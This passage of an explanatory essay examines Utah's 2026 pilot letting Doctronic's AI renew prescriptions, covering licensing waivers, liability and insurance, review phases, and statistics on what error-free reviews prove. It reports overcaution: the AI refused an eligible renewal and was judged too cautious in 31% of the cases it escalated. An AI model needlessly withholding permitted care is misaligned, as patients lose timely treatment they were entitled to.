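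But a penalty cannot give her more than 63 seconds. If she has no power to slow the queue, a heavier penalty will mostly persuade careful people to turn the job down. Penalties work much better on whoever sets her workload. Some American courts assess negligence with the Learned Hand formula, which Htin applies to AI. The formula requires a precaution if the burden of taking it is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In the example, a ten-minute check prevents an expected loss worth 113 minutes to the company, so the company would be negligent if it gave its reviewer only 63 seconds, however carefully she used them.

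## Removing the doctor's signature: Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

If reviewers have too little time to check properly, a regulator can make companies hire more of them or stop requiring the review. Utah is testing the second option for prescription renewals. In January 2026, it announced an agreement under which an AI agent from the company Doctronic may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. About seven months later, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

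### What the AI may renew

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules so that a company can test an AI system. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement was for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. It lists 192 drugs, including vitamins, birth control, antidepressants, blood thinners, and drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure.

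The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI compares the photo with dispensing records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If the renewal fits the guidelines, the AI sends it to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. It must pass the case to a doctor if the records conflict, the case is complicated or the patient may be having a bad reaction. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026)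 reports that when its reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system refused and transferred the request to a video consultation.

### A named doctor who need not look

Under Utah law, Doctronic's AI would normally be practising without a licence. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce the licensing requirement as long as the company keeps to the terms of their agreement, and it relaxed several rules on remote medical care. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

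Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, every prescription still names a doctor from an affiliated medical practice as the prescriber, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The Division agreed not to discipline this doctor for relying on the AI, provided that her only role is to be the named prescriber and she has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. Unlike a lawyer's signature under Rule 11, the doctor's name on one of these prescriptions would not certify that she had checked anything.

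This at least means the state will not punish a doctor for a decision she never saw. But the wording also gives doctors an incentive not to review files. A doctor who opens a file and carelessly approves it has done more than lend her name, so the Division could arguably discipline her, while a colleague who never looks is protected.

Doctronic must send the state monthly reports and disclose any complaint or harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time, which would remove the company's protection. The Medical Licensing Board, most of whose members are doctors, only advises the Division and cannot stop the trial.

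### Insurance in place of a signature

The agreement leaves patients' rights to compensation intact. Suppose the AI renews a blood thinner for a man whose kidney function has fallen sharply since his last blood test, and he suffers a serious bleed. He could sue Doctronic for designing or testing its system carelessly, and he could also sue the named doctor. Under the terms, he is her patient and each renewal is her practice of medicine, so she would struggle to deny that she owed him a duty of care. He would still have to show that she was careless, for example by approving a bad protocol for the AI.

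Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems with it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts had not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because no one had brought the question to them. If the doctor and the company were both careful, the patient might receive no compensation, unless a court recognised something like the English hospital's nondelegable duty and judged the renewal itself rather than how careful they had been.

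Doctronic's earlier terms would have left him with very little anyway. They included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called for the company to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The current terms instead limit the company's liability for renewals to the insurance that it or the affiliated practice carries. Doctronic told Marketplace that it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. The state's agreement does not require one, whereas the SRA made insurance a condition of authorising Garfield.Law.

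Insurance partly replaces a doctor's signature, because it means someone can afford to compensate a harmed patient. But liability insurance pays only if the insured party is liable, so it does not help a patient who cannot prove fault. The limit could also be too low if one faulty update harmed many patients. If the policy covered $3 million for all claims together and ten patients had each lost $1 million, they would get $300,000 each, unless a court refused to enforce the limit.

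The terms also require private arbitration for most disputes unless the patient opts out within 30 days, so courts may get few chances to answer Mello's question.

### How many renewals a doctor must review

Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone in that class. Axios, citing Politico, reported the same. The signed agreement sets a lower number, 250 patients across all the drugs together. It has three phases:

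- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Garfield.Law planned a similar move from checking every document to checking a sample. In Utah, the system must show consistent safety in one phase before the next begins, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The office can change the numbers in writing. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker test than the one in the agreement.

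The two versions of the 250 rule require very different amounts of review. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 per class would mean 2,250 reviewed renewals. Under the signed version, if 2% of the first 250 patients took blood thinners, doctors would have reviewed renewals for only five such patients before the AI could renew those drugs without prior approval.

### What 250 correct renewals would show

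The calculation for the drug maker's batch records also works in reverse. If doctors review *n* renewals and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the AI's error rate is the rate *p* at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 250 renewals the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%.

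| Renewals reviewed, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors still possible in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (first phase, one renewal per patient) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (first two phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 2,250 (250 in each of nine classes) | 0.13% | 130 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true number of errors could be far lower than the figure in the last column, or even zero. The 3/*n* approximation is too rough for the five patients on blood thinners, but the full formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the error rate, so the state can learn almost nothing about that class of drugs from five correct renewals.

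These figures assume that the reviewing doctor notices every error. If she notices half, 250 apparently correct renewals rule out only error rates above about 2.4%. The radiologists who saw wrong AI suggestions caught fewer than half of them, although a renewal may be easier to judge than a mammogram.

Rare but serious errors are the hardest to find this way. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 seriously harms a patient, or ten in 100,000. The first 250 renewals would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one such case, and the first 1,250 would have about a 12% chance. Sampling afterwards does not help much, because a 10% sample of the 100,000 renewals would miss all ten cases about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample would miss them about 60% of the time. Even when the sample caught a case, the patient might already have taken the drug.

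### The first five months

The state published its first results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare.

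In the remaining 3%, neither doctor was satisfied. At that rate, 3,000 of every 100,000 renewals that the AI recommended would satisfy neither doctor, though most of these would probably do no harm. About three months into the trial, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risks at worst. But a doctor had to approve every renewal during those months, so the lack of incidents is evidence about how safe the AI is when a doctor reviews its decisions.

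The review method also biased the 97% figure upward. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. To find errors that the first doctor missed, someone would also have to recheck a sample of the cases where that doctor agreed with the AI.

Both doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the file might still look complete to them, as Purolea's procedures might to a reviewer. The dispensing records also do not contain laboratory results. The office considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's full medical record, but worried that this would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept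 a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined both.

### When the system changes after the test

Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state welcomed the caution and wrote that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

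Tuning the AI to be less cautious would make the earlier results less informative. Out of 100 requests, the AI approved 72 and was too cautious with about nine. If Doctronic adjusted it to approve those nine as well, about one approval in nine would be of a kind it had never approved during the test. The adjusted AI might also approve some requests that it had been right not to approve before.

Under the agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep improving the system, but the review phases are based on the number of patients and do not restart after an update. Mello warned in a medical journal that a supplier may significantly change an AI tool after customers have accepted it, with less scrutiny than the tool received at first. The state could reduce this risk by requiring another round of full review after each significant change, much as a drug maker would rerun its tests on a new version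 of a checking agent.

Ordinary cases also cannot show how the system handles people who try to trick it. Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that firm blocks prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. That answer is reasonable for typical users, but someone who wants a drug they should not have will look for the rare request that works.

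### The doctors' objections

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also objected to treating renewals as low-risk administration.

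The state refused the next day. It said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the trial was already "operating safely at the standard of care", and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It has since formed a working group with the board.

Some members of the board, and members of the pharmacy board, also raised valid concerns about the drugs. The office then proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring recent laboratory results for several others, including two blood thinners. Yet its memorandum describes the list as already excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides confirm that one drug was removed, presumably flecainide. A count of successful renewals would probably not have exposed the problem with the list, because no serious incidents had been reported in the trial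 when the office proposed the change.

The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. It also raised concerns about automation bias and unclear liability, and opposed any move to automatic renewals without independently validated evidence. The office has since started an independent evaluation, which answers part of this objection. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the trial for lacking one, and warned that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. The agreement partly addresses the second concern by limiting how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician.

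### Compared with what?

The state and Doctronic argue that the existing system is dangerous too. The office's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, but that figure includes people who cannot afford the drugs, and faster renewals would not help them. About three months into the trial, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

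The memorandum also compares the AI with hurried doctors. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give some patients an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. The comparison fairly challenges the assumption that a doctor's signature means a careful check. It also weakens the state's reply to the board, which had relied on a doctor's review of every renewal to show that the trial was safe.

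According to the memorandum, precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited, which makes an upper bound of 1.2% on the AI's error rate hard to interpret. An AI that stays below 1.2% is safer than doctors if they wrongly renew 2% of prescriptions, but if they wrongly renew only 0.5%, 250 perfect cases cannot show that the AI is as good. To compare the two, Utah could send a random sample of requests through both Doctronic and ordinary clinics, then have independent doctors judge the decisions using the patients' full medical records, without knowing which ones came from the AI.
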